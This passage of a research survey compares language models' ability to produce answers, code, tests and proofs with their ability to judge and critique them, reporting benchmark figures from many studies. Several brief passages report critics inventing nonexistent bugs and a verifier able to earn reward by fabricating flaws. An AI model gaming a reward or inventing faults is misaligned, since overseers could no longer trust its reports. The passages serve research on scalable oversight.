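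The third task was logic in English. The speaker completed a conclusion with a colour, and the listener decided whether a stated conclusion followed. Llama-3 8B and the OLMo-2 models scored 25 to 48 points higher as listeners, but guessing true or false succeeds half the time, and guessing a colour usually succeeds less often. GPT-5 was at or near the maximum in both roles, and GPT-4.1 scored 28 points higher as a speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5% as a listener because a program could read just 5% of its verdicts.

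Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether a model that judged an item correctly tended to produce the right word for it. On the "a" or "the" task it usually did not. GPT-4o filled in the right word on 64% of the items it had judged correctly and on all of those it had judged wrongly, though there may have been very few of the latter. They conclude that a high score on a test of judging is poor evidence that a model will speak appropriately. The problems with the individual comparisons weaken that conclusion less than they weaken the claim that judging is generally easier, because the strongest models in the study mostly scored at least as well at producing words as at judging them.

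### Research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Unlike the earlier tasks, this one has no standard that somebody could look up. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, had Claude Opus 4.6 write three proposals for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten people with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5.

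Two researchers working separately preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so their first preferences were hardly usable. The team then had researchers discuss their scores in pairs and revise them. When one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. The final test keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which a strongly confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. The team estimates that another experienced researcher would agree with 77% of these labels.

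Recordings of the discussions show why agreement was low. About 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which rereading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about what an experiment would find, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A question such as "what research would help?" does not resolve the last two kinds of disagreement, so judges have to choose their own standard.

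The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top. Guessing would score 50% on average, and on 92 pairs it would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best score is therefore only just distinguishable from luck, and the other 18 are within the range that guessing would produce. The scores are even less certain because the same 50 proposals recur across the pairs.

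Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favored proposals that answered the question closely, although their instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had much more room to reason, but no other model improved consistently.

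The way the team built the test also makes it hard for a model. Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal, so the good and bad ones share a style. It also graded them in several rounds of best-of-N selection, which removed the ones it rated lowest before any person saw them. The remaining differences are largely those that a model judge had already missed or given little weight. A model that scores near chance on these pairs may still be useful for rejecting plainly bad ideas. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of material, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labeled with the reviewers' soundness scores.

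No study puts these results on the same scale as models' success at producing research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores more than 90,000 proposals from six models by how closely they match the papers that researchers published the following year. Experts who did not know which proposals came from models rated them below the real papers, with the smallest gap on presentation and the largest on expected success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, scores AI agents by how much their training methods reduce faults such as deception on public benchmarks. Neither paper's scores can be compared directly with a model's 60% agreement with a panel. In visual design, *DesignTaste* (2026) likewise scores the designs that models make, while separate tests score their choices between existing works.

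Saunders and colleagues' method would supply the missing scale. A model would write several proposals for each question and pick one, and researchers would rate its picks and a random selection without knowing which was which. Baig and colleagues already have most of the material, because people scored all three of Opus 4.6's proposals for each of the 45 questions. If Opus 4.6 then picked one proposal per question, comparing the average score of its picks with the average of all the proposals would give a GD gap for research proposals. With only 45 choices and raters who agree so little, the test could detect only a large gap.

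## Are models better at writing code or at judging it?

Models gain a little from choosing among their own programs, but they are unreliable at judging code just by reading it. Finding an input that breaks a nearly correct program can be much harder for them than writing a correct one. They also do badly at writing tests in advance that specify what every correct program must do.

### Tests as the answer key

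Unlike research proposals, programs can be checked against a nearly perfect answer key. A contest problem comes with hidden tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, so a computer can mark thousands of programs without a human rater. Researchers can use the same results to check a model's verdicts on those programs. They can also plant a bug, for example by changing "size > 0" to "size > 1", and know which version is wrong, unless the change doesn't affect what the program does.

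Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, has only three to five checks on most of them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's hidden tests and submitted them to the LeetCode website, which has its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

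Some benchmark tests are broken. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) dropped 86 of the 460 Java and Python problems in the CoderEval benchmark before using it. The benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests on 59 of them, an empty function passed on 9, and a function that only returned a fixed value, such as zero, passed on another 18.

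Weak tests overstate how well a model writes code and understate how well it judges code. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 programs pass, but 14 of those are wrong in ways the tests miss. The model's measured accuracy is 70%, but its true accuracy is 56%. A perfect judge would reject those 14 programs, and the tests would count each rejection as a mistake, so the judge would score 86% instead of 100%. The measured gap between judging and writing would be 16 points instead of 44.

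### Choosing among a model's own programs

*From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) had models write research code and then pick the best of their own attempts. GPT-4o solved 35.3% of the tasks with one attempt and got at least one of five attempts right on 48.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were 31.8% and 42.2%. Letting each model choose helped somewhat, so the GD gap was positive, but it was well below the 10 to 13 points that a perfect judge would have gained.

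Easy problems no longer leave much room for a gap between writing code and judging it. In *PerfArena* (2026), 13 recent models solved between 88.5% and 99.7% of LeetCode-style tasks on the first attempt, with GPT-6 Astra at the top. A perfect judge choosing between two of Astra's programs could raise its score by at most 0.3 percentage points. *Grading the Graders* reports a model that solved all 164 HumanEval problems unaided, so a judge could not improve its score.

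### Verdicts from reading alone

Solving the problem again helps a model judge code less than it helps it judge numerical answers, because two correct programs, like two correct proofs, can look very different. A model that has written its own program still has to work out whether the other one behaves the same way.

Crupi and colleagues had eight models write CoderEval functions and judge one another's, along with functions written by people. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. In Java, it accepted 72% of correct functions and 50% of incorrect ones. In Python, it accepted 46% and 35%. If a model solves a problem half the time, using a judge with those rates to choose between two attempts would raise the success rate by 5.5 percentage points in Java and less than 3 in Python, compared with 25 for a perfect judge.

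GPT-4-turbo was too lenient when judging Java and too strict when judging Python, and other studies also disagree about whether judges are too lenient or too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models checking code against its specification often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt was more elaborate. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs on HumanEval or a similar benchmark, but it rejected correct code much more often.

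High accuracy can hide poor judgment of code when most of the programs share one label. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) asked 12 models to label 1,860 programs as correct, unable to compile, or faulty in some other way. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80.1%, but a judge that always chose the third label would have scored 81.2%. That label was so common because the benchmark kept one program for each kind of failure on each problem, and this version merged seven kinds into one label. Claude distinguished the labels better than its accuracy suggests, with an F1 averaged over the three labels of 50.8, compared with 38.2 for GPT-4o and 29.9 for the constant answer. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model could solve a problem and still misjudge other programs written for it.

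*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models could pick the correct response from a pair without running anything. Its 5,352 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response, covered writing code, repairing code and writing tests. Models trained to reason did consistently better than the others, and Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, outperformed specially trained judges with up to 70 billion parameters. Swapping the order of the two responses could still change accuracy substantially. Judges also did better when they saw the writer's full response, including comments and reasoning, than when they saw only the code, so they may have been partly judging the explanation.

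The pairs for code writing come only from problems on which a model produced both right and wrong programs. Out of 1,055 problems, 430 pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 200 from Claude 4 Opus. If both models attempted every problem, Opus's programs were all right or all wrong on about four-fifths of them, and a judge choosing among those programs could not have helped.

Judging code by reading it may be good enough for some purposes. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), using a model judge to filter training solutions worked about as well as using structured test suites, and better than using a minimal set of tests.

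### Finding the input that breaks a program

A program has to be right on every valid input, so it can't be checked against a short list of conditions the way a 3-SAT answer can. A single failing input proves a program wrong, but finding one can take as much insight as solving the problem. *CodeHacker* (2026) says that in programming contests it is often no easier.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could expose the faults in 324 wrong programs from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model received the problem and the program, was told that the program was wrong, and had to produce a valid input that made it fail. A computer then compared the program's output with that of a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, succeeded on 8.6% of the programs and DeepSeek-R1 on 5.8%. Based on their contest ratings,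 the two models would have solved about 49% and 44% of the same problems from scratch. Letting o3-mini run code and make up to ten attempts did not improve its success rate, and giving it a correct solution raised the rate only to 9.3%.

The comparison favours writing, though. Sinha and colleagues preferred wrong programs that had passed all the official tests before a rival contestant broke them. They also removed 58 programs for which random inputs exposed the fault within a minute, and a model with a correct solution and a computer would have caught those easily. The remaining faults are subtle mistakes by human experts, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would catch its own. The solving rates are also estimated from ratings. The experiment does show that a model can be quite likely to solve a problem and still be unable to demonstrate a fault that it has been told is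 there.

### Writing the standard in advance

A judge evaluates one program at a time, but a test writer has to decide beforehand which programs will count as correct, including ones written in ways the test writer never considered. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* compares the two abilities in the same models.

The researchers sampled 2,464 programs for the HumanEval problems from two Qwen2.5 models and ran them against a strengthened set of tests, which 1,560 passed and 904 failed. Each model under study then read a problem and one program at a time and answered yes or no to whether the program was correct. Each model also wrote a test suite from the problem description alone, and the researchers ran the programs through that suite. Both tasks sort the same programs into right and wrong, so both can be scored with F1.

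| Qwen2.5 model, by parameters | F1 as judge | F1 of its test suites | Right programs its suites accept | Wrong programs its suites reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 33% | 94% |
| 7 billion | 0.85 | 0.31 | 19% | 98% |
| 14 billion | 0.74 | 0.44 | 29% | 97% |
| 72 billion | 0.90 | 0.59 | 42% | 97% |

The F1 scores make the judges look better than they are. A judge that said yes to every program would have an F1 of 0.78, which is higher than two of the four models scored. The same judge would score zero on the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). The published scores imply that TPR − FPR was at least 0.40 for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.59 for the 72-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.17 and 0.39 for their test suites, so judging was better for these two models. For the other two, the F1 scores don't show which was better.

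The same figures allow a rough comparison between judging programs and writing them. The two models that wrote the pool, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were right on 63% of their attempts. The 7-billion judge's F1 of 0.85 means it judged between 78% and 84% of the programs correctly, well above 63%. The 14-billion judge was correct on between 59% and 74%, so it may have been no better at judging than the two models were at writing.

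The suites mostly failed because they rejected correct programs. Of 164 suites that the 14-billion-parameter model wrote in a separate run, 115 ran properly but rejected the reference solution because an expected value was wrong or the suite tested a requirement that wasn't in the problem. For example, if a problem asks only for the largest number in a list, a suite might require an error for an empty list. One bad check is enough to reject every correct program. If a suite has eight checks and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, only 43% of its suites will have no mistakes.

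To confirm that the expected values were the weak point, the researchers replaced the wrong ones with the reference solution's output. The share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%, and those suites still rejected 95% of wrong programs. The model was therefore good at choosing inputs that expose bugs but bad at working out the correct outputs without running code. That is more a failure of generation than of judgment. It also casts doubt, at least for code, on the paper's description of the problem as one of omission, and the researchers concede that the mechanism for code is different.

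The paper's word-list task shows omission more clearly. Given 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", the 72-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.77 when it judged the words one by one and 0.48 when it listed all the words that fit. The smaller models could write the rule as a short program almost perfectly, so they interpreted the rule correctly.

These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, its F1 for listing words rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about the same as its F1 for judging them. Reasoning helped less consistently with test suites. On 80 of the problems, it raised the share of correct programs that Claude Opus 4.8's suites accepted from 49% to 79%. The share for GPT-5.1's suites fell from 39% to 32%, though that could be chance.

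### A contrary result on test oracles

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, found the opposite order, with most models better at writing a test oracle (the part of a test that states the expected result) than at judging one. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrote an oracle that passed 77.0% of the time, but it classified given oracles correctly only 63.4% of the time when the code was correct. DeepSeek V3 (75.9% and 68.2%) and GPT-3.5-turbo (62.4% and 53.6%) showed the same pattern. Codestral, a code-specialised model, was better at writing on correct code but equally good at both when the comparison included faulty code.

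*Judging Is Not Enumerating* reconciles the results by noting that writing one oracle is much less work than writing a standard for all correct programs. The difference in what the test writers could see probably matters more. Konstantinou and colleagues showed the models the code under test, which was always correct in the writing task, so a model could just record what the code did, whereas those writing the test suites saw only a description.

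Basing a test on what the code does fails when the code is wrong. In a later run, GPT-5-mini recognised 92.5% of correct oracles when the code was correct, but only 65.4% when the code contained a planted bug, because it tended to assume the code was right. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that a test written this way passes on the faulty program and helps preserve the bug. Some of the model's rejections of correct oracles were defensible. It often explained that the oracle was true but too vague to test anything, which is a reasonable objection, although it had been asked whether the oracle was correct.

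### When the judge can run the program

A model that runs code while judging a program doesn't have to work out what the program does. It only has to choose inputs and decide what results to expect, so a high score reflects both the model and the tool. Running code also affects writing scores, because a model that tests and repairs its program before submitting it has already done some judging. A comparison of writing and judging is fair only if the model can run code in both roles or in neither.

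Judges that run code still make errors. When *Coding Triangle* (2025) asked models whether test cases were correct, QwQ-32B was right on up to 90% of official cases, but models judging cases they had written tended to accept the wrong ones. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that on a few software problems, up to 10% of model-written tests passed wrong repairs and failed right ones. Tests also cannot distinguish between two repairs that pass the same number of them. Judges that only read the code avoid these problems but can rely on surface cues such as style.

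How a procedure uses test results also matters. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) had small models write 50 programs per problem, along with their own tests. CodeT, which looks for patterns of agreement between programs and tests, chose better than counting how many tests each program passed. With the same programs and tests, it gained 6.1 points over counting for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 3.4 for one with 7 billion.

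*Dockerless* (2026) presents a judge that uses tools to explore a software project before giving its verdict, but doesn't set up an environment to run the project.

Verifiers, like other programs, are hard to check because tests can miss the cases where they fail. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), an AI agent wrote a program to verify repairs to Django, a web framework, and included a restriction on file names. It tested the verifier on one correct repair, one incorrect repair and an empty one, and got the intended result each time. But the correct repair did not involve the restricted names, so the agent never learned whether its rule would reject other correct repairs.

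## How good are models' critiques compared with their verdicts?

Models are better at recognizing that an answer is wrong than at explaining why, and fixing the answer takes an explanation. When recent models correctly rejected a flawed mathematical proof, they failed to explain the error correctly about one time in five. That figure comes from a single benchmark, because very few studies score verdicts and critiques from the same model on the same answers.

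### Five scores for one critique

In the earlier puzzle, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. A model reasons that half of the vehicles must be trucks (step 1) and that 60 ÷ 2 = 30 (step 2). A critic replies that the answer is wrong because 60 ÷ 2 is not 30. The critic's verdict is right but its reason is false, because the division is correct and the mistake is in step 1. The vehicles form three equal parts, and the trucks are one of them. The model then tries again, using only the fact that 30 is wrong, and gets 20.

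| Way of scoring | Result for this critique | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | Right | Whether the reason is true |
| Human rating of validity and severity | Invalid | Flaws that the rater can't confirm |
| Naming a planted or known error | Missed | Other real flaws, and invented ones |
| Locating the first wrong step | Missed | Whether the critic understands the error, and worse errors later on |
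| Correctness of the revision | Full marks | Whether the critique caused the correction |

Human ratings can cover any kind of flaw, but raters struggle with obscure claims. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) therefore requires each critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can check within a fixed resource limit. This excludes true criticisms that take too many resources to confirm.

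Raters also have to judge how serious each flaw is, because many don't matter. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of 237 solutions reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning, but the error undermined the argument in only two of them. The other errors were in side remarks or abandoned attempts, or didn't affect the conclusion.

Even valid critiques can be useless for choosing between answers if they don't grade the severity of errors. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic model refuted all 195 solutions with wrong answers and 181 of the 195 with right answers. Humans checked eight of those 181 refutations and agreed with all eight. When the researchers paired each right-answer solution with a wrong-answer one, the critic favoured the right-answer solution in 16 pairs, the wrong-answer one in two, and neither in 177.

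Critiques are easy to grade when the model only has to locate the first wrong step. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of science and logic, the critic outputs the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. But the first error may be a harmless slip, so experts for *AdvancedMathBench* marked every error in a proof and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. Results also depend on what counts as a match. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares the errors that models report in mathematics papers with errors the papers' authors later corrected. Its method beat the baseline by a wider margin when a report had to match the corrected error at the same level, such as a whole theorem or one passage of its proof, than when any report inside the faulty theorem counted.

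*RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether the solution written after it is correct. This tests whether the critique serves its purpose, but the score also depends on the revising model, which may fail to use a good critique or succeed despite a bad one. Revision without a critique is therefore a useful control. In the 2022 OpenAI study, it did at least as well as revision with a critique for the same effort.

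### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Saunders and colleagues trained their critics only to imitate people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Raters saw four critiques of the same program, without knowing their source, and scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the bug, whether it left out anything serious, whether it contained invented or trivial problems, and how helpful it was overall.

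On the inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught far more of these bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poorer results mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

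The results are less clear for bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a person had already caught. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. In OpenAI's summary of the study, 63% is instead the rate at which raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

Critics that list more problems find more of the real ones. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of naming the planted bug and a 25% chance of describing a problem that doesn't exist. A critique with four independent comments then has a 59% chance of catching the bug, but a 68% chance of containing at least one invented problem. A score based only on whether the critic found the bug would reward it for listing everything that might be wrong.

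McAleese and colleagues found this pattern in their models and built a search procedure to control it. The critic writes 28 candidate critiques, each commenting on quoted passages of the program, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest total:

score = reward model's rating + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. The team did not know which balance would be best for training. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques about as comprehensive as the model's, with fewer invented problems.

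Later critics still invent problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes critics that make mistakes while tracing a correct solution to a programming contest problem line by line, then use the wrong result to argue that the program is faulty.

The study also tested critics on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Part of that difference may arise because the reviews with critiques covered only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

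CriticGPT's main results cover only critiques. McAleese and colleagues also trained models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program, which is the judging half of the test Leike had outlined on AXRP, but they used these models to confirm that the bugs were hard to spot.

OpenAI has since put a code reviewer into daily use. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that it reviews every proposed code change inside the company and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions show that its comments are useful, but not which bugs it missed.

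### Correcting an answer without help

To revise its own answer, a model has to judge it, critique it and then generate a new one. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. They compared letting the model decide whether to change its answer with using an answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds alone | With the answer key, up to two rounds |
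|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Much of the gain with the answer key requires no critique. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so four remain after a wrong answer. Guessing two of those four at random, and checking each guess against the key, would find the right option half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, most of the way to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

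When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own GSM8K answers without outside feedback, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to judge whether its answers are correct. The wording of the review prompt also affected the results, but none of the three prompts they tried improved on GPT-4-Turbo's first answers on GSM8K. The smallest loss was half a percentage point.

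Huang and colleagues traced some of the reported successes of self-correction to a poor first prompt. In an earlier study where a model wrote sentences from a list of keywords, self-correction had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

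These models are now old, and the conclusion was soon in dispute. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues the opposite, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still describes a "blind spot". Training seems to make a large difference. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained it with a reward that covered both:

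reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assigned score × quality of its self-analysis)

The model therefore earned a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it. After training, its proofs improved as it revised them for up to eight rounds, stopping when it gave itself full marks. The trained verifier measured that improvement, so the same model family wrote and graded the proofs. Human experts graded the competition results, in which the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad after a much larger search.

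### Critics trained on the revisions they lead to

Asking people to rate critiques is slow, so several teams in 2025 trained critics on whether answers revised using their critiques were correct. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code critic called CTRL from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. CTRL first learned to imitate critiques written by a model that had access to test results. It then wrote several critiques of the same program, a fixed generator revised the program in response to each one, and CTRL earned a reward when a revision passed the tests.

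The study reports verdicts and revisions for the same critics on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The generator passed 7.9% of the problems before any critique. The last two columns are percentages of all problems.

| Critic | F1 of its verdicts | Pass rate after one revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
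| Trained by imitation | 68.6 | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Then trained on revisions | 69.1 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Imitation raised the F1 by 7.4 points without improving the revisions. Reinforcement learning then added 3.4 points to the pass rate, while the F1 rose by only 0.6. A critic can therefore get better at verdicts without writing more useful critiques, or write more useful critiques with little improvement in its verdicts. F1 and pass rates are on different scales, so the difference between the two columns is not a CD gap.

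The F1 in the table averages the scores for passing and failing programs. The paper reports a higher score for passing programs, which is odd when 92% of the programs fail. The labels on the two scores may be swapped, or the verdicts may cover a different mix of programs. Swapped labels would not change the average.

Breaking correct programs matters more as the rounds add up. If a critic fixes a share f of wrong programs and breaks a share b of correct ones each round, the pass rate settles at f/(f + b). The untrained critic fixed 2.5% of wrong programs and broke 23% of correct ones, which gives a limit of about 10%. The trained critic fixed 5.1% and broke 11%, which gives about 32%. After five rounds, the pass rate was 9.2% with the untrained critic and 16.2% with the trained one. With constant rates, the trained critic would have reached 22% by then. It probably fell short because the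 programs still failing after a few rounds are the hardest.

The gains were uneven in other settings. CTRL raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0% with one critique, but on LiveCodeBench an untrained Qwen critic helped GPT-4o more than CTRL did.

Critics can also become less reliable over repeated rounds of critique. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, a critic that had seen earlier drafts accepted incomplete proofs of one problem at seven iterations, but a fresh critic rejected all seven.

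*Critique-RL* reports that when a critic was rewarded only for the generator's revisions, its verdicts improved on either right or wrong answers and got worse on the other kind. Some reward formulas made the critic too cautious. It encouraged the generator to leave everything alone, which protected right answers but improved few wrong ones. A formula that gave five times as much reward for repairing a wrong answer as for keeping a right one made the critic too aggressive, and it damaged more right answers.

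The paper's remedy is to train the verdict first, with a direct reward for getting it right, and then to add the reward for revisions. These are the results when Qwen2.5-7B acted as both the generator and the starting point for the critic:

| Critic | MATH: right verdicts | MATH: accuracy after revision | GSM8K: right verdicts | GSM8K: accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.7% | – | 75.7% |
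| Trained by imitation | 67.6% | 51.8% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| CTRL's method | 71.4% | 53.9% | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| Critique-RL | 85.2% | 58.4% | 90.4% | 87.7% |

Verdicts and revisions improve together on GSM8K, but the gain in verdicts is small. A critic that called every answer correct would be right 75.7% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the imitation critic. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, imitation critics gave right verdicts 62–69% of the time but lowered final-answer accuracy by 3.5 to 3.9 points.

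With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, the first stage, which trained the verdict, raised verdict accuracy by 12.2 points, to 78.7%, but accuracy after revision by only 1.7 points, to 45.9%. The second stage added 4.1 points to verdict accuracy and 2.7 points to accuracy after revision.

Another test isolated the quality of the critiques by taking the verdicts from an answer key. Every critic did better this way, and Critique-RL's critic still led to the best revisions, so its advantage can't come from better verdicts alone.

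Related methods use different rewards. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both verdicts and revisions, and reports that imitation alone did not produce thorough critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) prefers critiques that lead to better revised answers, so the critiques themselves don't need grading. *ReCrit* (2026) separates changing a wrong answer from abandoning a right one, since a critic that always demands changes would cause both.

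### Verdicts and reasons on the same answers

Subtracting critique scores from verdict scores requires a study that measures both on the same answers and the same scale. Several benchmarks come close. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) requires a verdict, the first wrong step and an explanation of the error, and *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) tests whether evaluators can detect an error and whether they can locate it. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that also read images, reports verdict accuracy and a grade for the written critique, but the two are on different scales, since the grade is set relative to a reference critique fixed at 8 points. Only two studies, both from 2026, allow a direct subtraction.

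*AdvancedMathBench*, the larger of the two, had eleven models each judge 888 model-written proofs four times. It scores the verdicts on their own, then again requiring a sound reason for each. The two scores differ almost entirely on invalid proofs, since a judge that accepts a valid proof has no error to explain.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason | Difference |
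|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 18.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 9.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 |

The average difference across all eleven models is 12.3 points. Depending on the model, 73% to 92% of correct rejections came with a sound reason.

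Some of the unsound rejections are probably correct only by chance. GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or unusual notation as a serious error. If it also rejects 21.1% of the invalid proofs whose real error it misses for such reasons, this would account for 9.5 points of its 18.2-point difference. The same calculation gives 2.3 of the 2.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8, which rarely rejects anything. A stricter judge therefore tends to show a larger difference, even if it is no worse at explaining the errors it finds.

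The marking is fairly reliable but not independent. The model gpt-oss-120B marked the explanations by comparing them with the experts' notes. It agreed with human markers 96.7% of the time, but it was also one of the eleven models being tested.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between a sound answer and one with a planted error, and give a reason. On 245 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 89.7% of the time, and did so with a reason that identified the error 76.9% of the time, a difference of 12.8 points. GPT-4o-mini scored about 27.1% and 20.3%, a difference of 6.8 points. GPT-4o-mini gave a good reason for 75% of its correct choices, but that figure makes it look better than it is because it excludes the pairs it got wrong.

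Those differences are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the share of Sonnet's correct choices that came with a good reason runs from 57% to 100%. The published shares also seem to come from very small samples, since 75.0% is three out of four and 85.7% is six out of seven. In a check against a human, the model that marked the reasons was sometimes too strict and never too lenient, so the true differences may be smaller.

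The 2022 method can produce a negative difference, but these two studies cannot, because every answer with a right verdict and a sound reason also counts as a right verdict. Only the size of their difference is informative.

The gap between critiques and verdicts can be small when the error is easy to point to. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests judges on answers that draw on retrieved documents. When the judges flagged a planted error, they cited the altered passage 94.0–98.5% of the time. This rate excludes errors the judges missed, and citing the right passage is easier than explaining a broken proof.

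Models' critiques can even score better than their verdicts when the location of the error is scored separately. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, the evidence the models cited in the faulty note overlapped the sentence containing the error 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a random choice. Yet the models often called both notes wrong, and in 38% of those failures they cited the relevant sentence in both. The overlap is weak evidence of good critiques, because a model that also objects to the correct version of the sentence has found the right place without finding the error.

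Training can improve a model's critiques without making its verdicts more accurate. Shao and colleagues first rewarded a verifier for predicting the score experts gave a proof, so it could earn the reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if it invented the flaw. They then added a second model that checked whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model both helped train the verifier and measured the quality of its analyses, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what that model accepts.

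In a similar experiment in *AdvancedMathBench*, rewarding sound reasons also improved the verdicts. The judge rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, up from 67.3%, a difference of at most five proofs in a test set of 94.

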